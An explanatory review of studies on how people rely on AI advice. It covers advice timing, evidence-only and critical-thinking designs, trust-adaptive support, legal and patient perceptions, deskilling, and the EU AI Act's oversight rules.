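In the third face-matching experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the AI's verdict on screen from the start. For another 40, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then keep or change their answer. They knew this rule, so if no verdict appeared, they could tell that the AI agreed.

People who saw the AI's advice only when their first answer disagreed with it got 93.2% of the pairs right, compared with 92.5% for the AI alone. The published percentages imply that their first answers were right 88.3% of the time, and that people who saw the advice from the start got 92.3% right. The difference between the two ways of showing advice could be due to chance.

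The same percentages also give the number of wrong final answers among the 3,440 decisions in each design:

| | Advice only on disagreement | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (3,182 decisions) | 138 | 192 |
| AI wrong (258 decisions) | 97 | 73 |
| Total | 235 | 265 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Yet in one of their breakdowns, underreliance was lower when people saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with their first answer (4.0% of all decisions) than when they saw it from the start (5.6%). The two findings use different denominators. People rejected right advice 138 times, which is 4.0% of all 3,440 decisions. But they were shown right advice only 338 times, after a wrong first answer, and they rejected it in 41% of those cases.

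People who saw every verdict from the start rejected only 6% of the right ones, compared with that 41%, but most of those verdicts were on pairs that they would have judged correctly anyway. If they too would have been wrong on about 338 pairs by themselves, their 192 mistakes mean that they ended up with the wrong answer on about 57% of those pairs. On this like-for-like count, people made better use of right advice when it appeared only on disagreement, where they rejected 41% of it.

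Participants did worse when the AI was wrong. Measured overreliance was lower, at 0.9% of decisions instead of 2.1%, but this counts only the 31 cases in which people saw a wrong verdict and switched to it. In another 66 cases, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no verdict appeared. A user who knows that verdicts appear only when the AI disagrees will take the absence of one as confirmation.

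The researchers attribute this design's poor results when the AI was wrong to the blind spot, and report that the results favour this design if those 66 cases are left out. But leaving them out isn't fair to the other design, whose 73 mistakes probably include many that people would have made alone. Showing the verdict from the start wouldn't have warned anyone about a shared mistake either, since the AI would have appeared to agree. If about 66 mistakes would have happened anyway in each design, wrong verdicts added 31 in this design and only about 7 in the other. People may find it more unsettling to be contradicted after answering, but this is only a guess, since there were just three wrong verdicts per person in each design.

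In this experiment, the AI's silence still meant the person's answer was probably right, because answers that the person and the AI shared were right 98% of the time. The figure is 90% in the earlier 100-case example, where both are less accurate. It would be even lower if the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases as its users.

People also rated their confidence after each disagreement. They were most confident when they had rejected wrong advice. When they had corrected their own answer by accepting right advice, they were no more confident than when they had made a mistake.

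### Evidence without a recommendation

In hypothesis-driven support, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the AI presents evidence for and against each possibility for the user to weigh, instead of recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this design with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people.

In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether the words included a set with a given theme, such as related names hidden among misleading words. They did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI. Three groups received a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got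 no recommendation.

The researchers used signal detection theory to separate how well people could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart from how much evidence they wanted before saying yes. Let *H* be the share of puzzles with the theme where a person says yes, and *F* the share of puzzles without it where they also say yes. *Z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

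sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A positive *c* means that the person tends to say no unless the evidence is strong, and a negative *c* that they say yes easily. Two people can be about equally accurate and still make different mistakes:

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Right answers if half the puzzles have the theme |
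|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 | 80% |
| Says yes easily | 90% | 34% | 1.7 | −0.4 | 78% |

If "yes" meant naming a suspect, the second person would accuse far more innocent people.

Benk and Miller found no clear differences between the groups in accuracy or sensitivity. But compared with working without AI, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation. In both recommendation groups, the threshold also fell between the practice puzzles and the test. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Participants who saw evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw just a recommendation.

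The shift, which the paper calls a hidden bias, wasn't necessarily harmful. The baseline threshold was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. If about half of the puzzles had the theme and both mistakes were equally bad, the ideal threshold would be near 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. The paper compares each design with a no-AI condition, and doesn't establish that the drops of 0.09 and 0.19 differ from each other.

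Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices. They infer this from finding that participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes but had similar thresholds. The participants were laypeople doing word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

Withholding the AI's recommendation doesn't always conceal it, because users can often see which answer has the stronger evidence. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) asked people to predict house prices and showed one group evidence for and against each price range, but not the AI's prediction. When that group's first answers differed from the prediction, they switched to it 39% of the time, compared with 41% for people who saw the prediction.

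### An AI that questions the user's reasons

Tian and colleagues were mainly interested in another design, which they call AI-assisted critical thinking. The software examines the user's answer and the reasons for it, whereas most advice is about the AI's answer. It never reveals its own prediction.

The user sees eight facts about a house and predicts whether its price was low (under $100,000), medium or high (over $200,000). They also select the facts they based this on and rate their confidence. The AI then calculates how likely the user's answer would be if those facts were all it knew, and repeats the calculation with one fact added or removed:

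change = P(user's answer | user's facts and one more) − P(user's answer | user's facts)

Suppose someone predicts a high price for a house because of its living area and overall condition. From these two facts alone, the AI gives "high" a probability of 60%. Adding the age of the house lowers this to 45%. The system treats any change of more than 4 percentage points as important, so it identifies the age as missing evidence against the user's answer. It also looks for facts that weaken the user's case and for a strong argument for a different answer.

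Before pointing out the problem, the system asks how the user's confidence would change if they took the house's age into account, and the user answers with a slider. The system then gives its own estimate and shows how often similar houses in its training data had the price the user predicted. The user can revise their answer, reasons or confidence before the system moves on to the next kind of problem.

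In a trial with 402 people, each participant who had AI help used it for ten houses. The AI was right about 80% of them. The researchers compared the critical-thinking system with ordinary recommendations, which came with an explanation and a confidence figure:

| | Ordinary recommendation | AI-assisted critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
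| Final answer differed from the AI when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The system reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Out of 100 decisions with this AI, people would match about 2.5 fewer wrong predictions and reject about 6.3 more right ones. People who used the system were not significantly more or less accurate than any other group, including people without AI. The system also didn't help people do better when they later worked on five more houses without AI.

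"Overreliance" is an awkward term here because people using the critical-thinking system never saw the AI's prediction. Some of the 54.3% must be people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own. Hiding the prediction may also explain part of the reduction. The questions probably contributed too, since these users switched to the AI's answer in only 24% of disagreements, compared with 39% among people who saw evidence for each answer.

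The drop in overreliance was limited to people who knew something about real estate, had a degree, or described themselves as very familiar with AI. Such people may find it easier to make sense of changing probabilities, although the trial wasn't designed around these subgroups. Of the 102 users who gave a valid answer about their preference, 75 preferred a plain recommendation, 22 preferred the critical-thinking system, and 5 had no preference. Some complained of too much information, and others said it made them doubt their answers.

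### Support that adapts to the case and the user

Each kind of help works better in some situations than in others, so software could choose between them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained such a system in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Its users chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. For each choice, the system could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or those two on request.

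The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions earn the highest reward, to find the best kind of help for each situation. The reward was:

(1 − *λ*) × accuracy on this decision + *λ* × accuracy on a later question without help

The system optimizes only for getting the current decision right when *λ* = 0, and only for what the user learns when *λ* = 1. The system distinguishes 64 situations, based on the topic of the question, the user's knowledge, whether the user enjoys effortful thinking, and the AI's uncertainty.

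In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those whose help was chosen for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people given any other kind of support, including those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. They could also outperform both unaided people and the AI alone. Help chosen for learning produced more learning than help chosen for accuracy only in the smaller experiment, and only among people who didn't particularly enjoy effortful thinking.

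The accuracy result has a serious limitation. The "uncertainty" variable in the experiments recorded whether the AI was actually right, although Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is. The system could therefore learn to withhold wrong recommendations, which made up about 29% of the total. A real system wouldn't have this information. If it did, it could do better still by recommending the other set of exercises.

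The researchers acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic but say it made the results easier to interpret. The experiments show that the best kind of help varies with the situation, but they don't show how much of the gain would remain with an ordinary confidence score. The evidence on confidence displays suggests that this depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

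Help on request has a weakness, because some users ask for it much less than others. In the data, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were more than twice as likely to ask as those who didn't.

### Support that adapts to trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the AI's behaviour to how much users trusted it. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, 30 per person. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

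People's trust ratings predicted whether they then followed the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore tried to push in the opposite direction. If trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. One experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. These are the results for questions where the person and the model first disagreed:

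| | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Timing seems to matter. In other experiments with a simulated AI, the same explanations were generally less useful when people saw them on every question, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

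The comparisons in the table aren't quite between equal groups. People were randomly assigned to groups, but the explanations could change their trust, and so change which questions counted as low-trust or high-trust. The groups were also small. Larger trials could measure how much the adapted advice improves accuracy over a whole session, including questions where people didn't disagree with the AI.

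Outside an experiment, the greater difficulty is knowing how much someone trusts the AI, since few people would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust from the interaction itself, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. For new users, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51.

They were even less useful for detecting the moments when the AI should change its behaviour. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the detected moments are real) and recall (how many of the real moments the method detects):

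F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

No method scored above 0.5 for either low or high trust. For instance, a method with 50% precision and recall would miss half of the high-trust moments, and half of its warnings would go to people whose trust wasn't high. Mistakes could do harm, because an explanation meant to reassure a sceptic might encourage someone who already follows the AI too readily.

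Even a perfect measure of trust wouldn't show whether the advice was right. High trust in an AI that is much more accurate than the user may be sensible, and the researchers suggest that future work compare trust with the AI's actual reliability. Both the trust ratings and the estimates depended on feedback after every question, which many real users don't get.

### Second opinions on request

Users could also check the AI against another adviser. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked online workers to use an AI's help to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When the workers automatically saw a second opinion, overreliance fell but underreliance rose, and accuracy didn't clearly change. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from another worker or another AI.

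Second opinions often contradicted the AI when it was right, which confused people. They might avoid some of this confusion if they asked for another opinion only when they doubted the AI. To test this, the researchers gave 336 people 20 reviews each, of which the AI judged 15 correctly. Some participants could click a button to see what another worker thought. Depending on the participant's group, these workers agreed with the AI fairly often or less often.

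Only 34% of people with the more agreeable workers and 39% of those with the less agreeable ones ever clicked the button to ask. Those who did were slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong (51% compared with 47%, and 43% compared with 37%), but this difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, the button increased underreliance and did not clearly reduce overreliance.

Lu and colleagues then matched people who had asked at least once with similar people who never had the option. Among the 31 who asked the more agreeable workers, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and underreliance didn't rise significantly. Among the 44 who asked the less agreeable workers, overreliance fell but underreliance rose.

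A second adviser who often agrees with a fairly accurate AI will less often talk people out of the AI's right answers, which could explain the better result. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that most people hadn't asked, and matching on age, education and similar traits can't rule out other differences, such as that people who ask may be more careful. Those who asked the more agreeable workers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could also be due to chance.

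### Comparing the designs

The table compares each design with advice shown from the start, except in the last two rows, where the baseline is the same advice without the addition.

| Design | When the advice is wrong | When the advice is right | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No clear change | Slightly more mistakes | Users miss corrections they don't think they need |
| Advice only on disagreement | More mistakes | Fewer mistakes | A first answer every time, and no warning of shared mistakes |
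| Evidence without a recommendation | Less readiness to say yes than with a recommendation, but no clear change in accuracy | Same | About 20 seconds more per decision |
| AI-assisted critical thinking | Less overreliance | More underreliance | Higher mental demand, and most users prefer a recommendation |
| Help chosen by a trained system | Higher accuracy overall | Higher accuracy overall | The tested version had to know when the AI was wrong |
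| Advice adapted to trust | Less overreliance when trust is high | Less underreliance when trust is low | Needs frequent trust ratings |
| Second opinions on request | No clear change across all users | More underreliance across all users | Most users never ask |

AI-assisted critical thinking and showing advice only on disagreement suit very different AIs. In the face-matching experiment, the second design lowered the error rate by 1.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 9.3 points when the AI was wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong less than about 15% of the time (1.7 / (1.7 + 9.3) ≈ 0.15).

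The critical-thinking system would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong much more often. It made people reject 7.9 percentage points more of the AI's right predictions and match 12.7 points fewer of its wrong ones. Even if every avoided match had become a right answer, the AI's error rate would have to exceed 7.9 / (7.9 + 12.7), or about 38%, for accuracy to rise. The real threshold is probably higher, because with three price ranges, someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

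## Whether users keep reflective control

A radiologist can read an image of a dog's chest correctly just by copying the AI. Reflective control requires users to have their own reasons, be able to compare the advice with them, and accept or reject it for reasons. This is a working term, not an established scale, but researchers or hospitals could check its four parts.

| Part | A possible check |
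|---|---|
| Own reasons | Before the AI's report appears, ask what in the image supports the answer |
| Awareness of conflict | Afterwards, ask whether the AI agreed |
| Ability to revise | Give people a mix of right and wrong advice, and see whether they change their answers more often for the right advice |
| Ownership of the result | Ask whether they would defend the decision as their own, and on what grounds |

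People can have some of these without the others. A radiologist may notice that the AI disagrees, have a good reason to think it is wrong, and still follow its advice because they are behind schedule.

### Control in philosophy

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners want humans to keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but the phrase had no agreed definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have too little information to influence anything that matters. Even a person whose actions do make a difference may lack control if they don't understand what the system can do. A radiologist who accepts every red triangle resembles the person with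 the button, while one who thinks an 80% accurate tool is 95% accurate misunderstands what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Tracing requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different.

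With AI advice, a person makes the final decision, so the test has to cover the person and the tool together. The question is whether the final answer would have changed if the image had looked different. Yan's experiment with student teachers comes close to testing this for advice. Those who decided before seeing the advice changed their answers much more often after good advice than after misleading advice, so their decisions depended on the quality of the advice.

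The two conditions build on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) illustrates the theory with a driver who turns right. Unknown to the driver, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right even if they had tried to go left. The driver still steers the car to the right in the normal way, which Fischer calls guidance control, but lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go somewhere else. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

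On this view, a person can agree with an AI and still be in control. A radiologist who sees fluid and reports it is responsible for that answer, even if the hospital's software would have overruled any other answer. But the same software would stop the radiologist from correcting the AI's mistakes, so a person who is supposed to catch errors also needs the power to change the result.

Fischer also separates recognising a good reason from acting on it. In the smaller experiment by Agudo and colleagues, many people recognised the evidence but didn't act on it. They judged the witness statements correctly, then abandoned that judgement once they saw the AI's rating.

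Finally, Fischer requires that the way a person reaches a decision be their own, which rules out brainwashing and hypnosis. Whether it is their own depends partly on what they believe about themselves. AI advice is very different from brainwashing, but people can be wrong about what influenced them. In the experiment with product summaries, participants often gave more credit to the reviews when the AI summary had changed their ratings more. So a user's feeling that a decision was their own is weak evidence that it was.

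People also disagree about which reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an argument that only good reasons do, not every motive a person might act on. On this view, a radiologist who overrules the AI out of irritation isn't exercising control in the relevant sense. But if a good reason is a reason for anyone, responding to it doesn't show who is in control. A very accurate AI working alone might respond to the evidence in an X-ray better than any doctor, even though no doctor controlled the result.

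### What a first answer secures

Recording an answer first mainly helps users notice conflicts with the AI's advice, because they have their own answer to compare it with. But they still have to look at the advice, and the veterinary radiologists often spent very little time on it.

A first answer is weaker evidence of a person's own reasons, because someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming can enter anything to get to it. A hospital could check for this by comparing first answers with the answers of similar staff who work without AI. If the first answers are clearly worse, people are probably skipping the thinking that the step is meant to protect.

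Software could prompt users for their reasons as well as their answer. AI-assisted critical thinking does this, but users found it more demanding than a plain recommendation. Sánchez cites the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's recommendation that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice on grounds other than that the AI gave it, and that they write the justification down. Even a doctor who agrees with the AI would need to say what else supports the diagnosis.

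The two-stage flow lets people revise their first answer, but the veterinary radiologists rarely did. Their low switch rate alone doesn't show whether they considered the AI's view and rejected it or barely read it. Refusing to revise isn't the same as reflecting, since a user who always keeps their first answer pays no more attention to the quality of the advice than one who always copies it.

Users can therefore be more accurate without having more control, so anyone who wants both has to measure both. In the 100-case example, the person who copies every answer gets 80 right, while the cautious user, who weighs the advice with some skill, gets 77.8. A designer can also raise accuracy without giving users more control, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did by exaggerating the AI's confidence.

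A user's first answer also records what they thought before seeing the AI's advice, which makes it easier to tell who was responsible for a mistake. It is less certain whether people feel responsible. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the concern that doctors who share responsibility with developers and hospitals may feel less accountable, and so check AI recommendations less carefully.

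### How jurors judge the order of steps

Other people also care how a doctor used an AI. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist disagreed.

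In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist who read once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read twice. With 282 people, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The outcome and the error were the same in both versions, so jurors credited the procedure. But the radiologist who judged first had also looked at the scan twice. Jurors may have valued the independent judgement, the extra care, or both. A version with two readings after the AI's flag would help separate these explanations. The participants also read a short scenario, whereas real jurors hear from experts and discuss the case.

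Earlier experiments by the same group, using the same brain bleed, show how much an AI's disagreement can hurt a doctor in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist hadn't. In a similar case about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient.

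When the AI had also missed the bleed, only half of jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share fell to a third when jurors learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suggests in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that people believe AI is more accurate than it is. If so, jurors can have the same wrong beliefs about an AI as its users do.

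These verdicts give doctors a reason to accept every flag. A jury may punish a doctor for rejecting a correct flag, while accepting a false one may only lead to another scan. Unnecessary tests still cause the patient anxiety and discomfort, and someone has to pay for them. Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases this kind of defensive medicine an untested hypothesis. But if the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI is too great, a doctor has little control over the decision, even when the interface lets them override it.

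Reading each scan twice takes longer, and Bernstein says each practice has to weigh the extra time against its legal risk. To reduce that risk, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

### How patients judge it

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In a first experiment with 489 people, participants trusted the medical decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis to the doctor than when the doctor had used no AI. Their trust was not lower when the AI only highlighted features in the images. Many also said, unprompted, that doctors should form their own view before looking at the AI's.

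The second experiment, with 570 people, tested that idea. These are the average ratings of trust on a seven-point scale:

| | Doctor saw the AI's output with the images | Doctor judged first |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

The rating was 5.17 without AI. When the doctor judged first, trust with a diagnostic AI was no longer significantly lower than with an AI that highlighted features or with no AI. Judging first made no difference when the AI only highlighted features, perhaps because participants already saw the diagnosis as the doctor's own.

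The order had less effect on what people said they would do. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.38 when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis straight away and 5.67 when the doctor judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. Every visit ended with a worrying result, and people may want treatment in that situation regardless of how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

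The participants were about 25 years old on average, but two of the four visits involved diseases more common in older people. Participants also didn't learn whether the AI had agreed with the doctor. The doctor explained an initial assessment to the patient before consulting the AI, so some of the extra trust may have come from that explanation. A doctor who silently recorded a first answer might not gain as much trust.

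Patients seem to assume that doctors are better protected from the AI's mistakes if they make their own judgment before seeing its advice. Trials of showing the advice before and after that judgment only partly support this, so a hospital could win patients' trust with a procedure that does little to improve its accuracy.

### Skill over time

People who let an AI do their thinking may become worse at doing the task without it. Many people worry about this, but few have measured it. Sánchez's review found only one study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI routinely.

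In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
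|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they hadn't randomly assigned anyone to use AI. The patients whom doctors examined without AI may have been different after AI was introduced, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The study can't show whether the decline would last.

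The same kind of AI helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. Sánchez reports one randomised trial in which it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and another in which it raised it from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose a clinic gains as much as in one of these trials when it uses AI, and loses 6 points when it doesn't. If *u* is the share of colonoscopies without AI, the clinic finds fewer adenomas overall only when:

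6*u* > gain × (1 − *u*)

*u* would have to exceed about 71% with a gain of 14.4 points, and about 59% with a gain of 8.8 points. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the trials took place in different populations and most of the gains were in small adenomas. Still, even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting if the AI is nearly always available. The loss matters more to a clinic whose system often fails, or to a doctor who later moves to a hospital without the AI.

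Some effects appear much sooner, within a single game. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, from amateurs to masters, play full games with help from an AI. At critical moments, the AI either told them the best move or only warned them that the decision was important. Players who were told the move did better at those moments, but made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Players who were only warned improved less at those moments, but they also played better on later moves.

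Poulidis and colleagues think that being told the answer interrupted players' thinking. A strong move may also have led to positions that players didn't understand because they didn't know the plan behind it. Either way, they lacked reasons of their own when they next had to decide alone. The change happened within a single game, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill. Both kinds of help were better than none, but novices benefited less from the warnings than experts did.

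The earlier experiment with chess students measured a different effect, slower learning, since even the students who could ask for help whenever they liked still improved.

It isn't known whether deciding before seeing the AI's advice preserves skill. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mainly tested designs that ask users to decide first in single sessions. De Jong asks whether, over months, people might learn to click through requests to think, as they do with repeated security warnings, or might come to reflect only when the software asks them to, and so be worse off without it. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid these designs, since customers may prefer a rival tool that gives the answer straight away.

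### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, credit and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also allow overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much, which the article names as automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

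Article 14's right to disregard or reverse an output protects the ability to revise, and knowing the system's limits helps people use that ability well. But the article doesn't require anyone to form a judgement before seeing the AI's. It comes closest in a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border work, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though both may see the system's answer first.

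Making users aware of automation bias may also do little by itself, since wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. An on-screen warning could make users aware of the problem without making them better at spotting wrong advice.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

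### When the AI is far more accurate

If an AI is much better than its users, asking them to think for themselves can cost a lot of right answers. In a study published in *Science* and described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The very hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians had reference materials for them. The table gives their accuracy, followed by what it would imply for 100 cases if their errors were independent:

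| | Very hard cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians right | 36% | 47% |
| Only the AI right | 53 cases | 42 cases |
| Only the physician right | 6 cases | 9 cases |

On the very hard cases, a physician who caught every AI mistake they could would gain 6 diagnoses. They would lose more than that if they rejected the AI's advice in over about 12% of the 53 cases where only the AI was right. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors rejected 40% of the AI's correct diagnoses even when their trust in it wasn't low. At that rate, the physician would lose 21 diagnoses and gain at most 6. Better calibration could reduce the net loss, but even a perfect human check would add little.

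Access to a better adviser doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Under these conditions, leaving the decision to the physicians reduced accuracy, and patients could reasonably ask how they benefited from it.

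One answer is accountability, since a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can question a doctor and, if necessary, sue. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues that patients have a right to know who or what made the judgements about their care, and that doctors should tell them when AI has played a meaningful part. This supports keeping an honest record of who decided, but it doesn't necessarily require a human to make every decision. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the responsible person could be someone who helped design the system. Requiring a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis they can't assess may only give the patient someone to blame.

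A doctor may also be more useful on unusual cases than the averages suggest, because the AI may lack information about how ill a patient looks or may not have been trained on patients like those in a particular hospital. But doctors may not notice when the AI fails. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so it is hard for them to judge the error rate. Regular audits would probably catch this kind of failure sooner than more careful thought about each alert.

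An accurate prediction is also less likely to settle a decision that depends on values. An AI may correctly predict that an operation would add six months to a patient's life without knowing whether the patient wants to spend part of that time in hospital. Even the choice of what to predict can involve a value judgement. Sánchez describes an algorithm that was meant to find the most ill patients for extra care, but selected them by predicting their future medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm overlooked many of them. In a simulation, predicting illness instead raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm already predicted costs accurately, so predicting them better wouldn't have helped. A doctor thinking harder about one patient wouldn't have seen the problem either, because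 finding it required questioning the choice to predict costs.

Retained skill still matters because hospitals need people who can work when the AI fails and who know enough to test a new one. Hospitals could maintain those skills by having doctors practice regularly without AI, instead of asking them to deliberate over every case.

Another option is to divide the cases between the AI and doctors. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident. Doctors would handle the rest and see the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This would reserve human judgement for the cases where it is most likely to help. But doctors would no longer see the cases the AI handles, so they would get less practice with them and couldn't catch the AI's mistakes.
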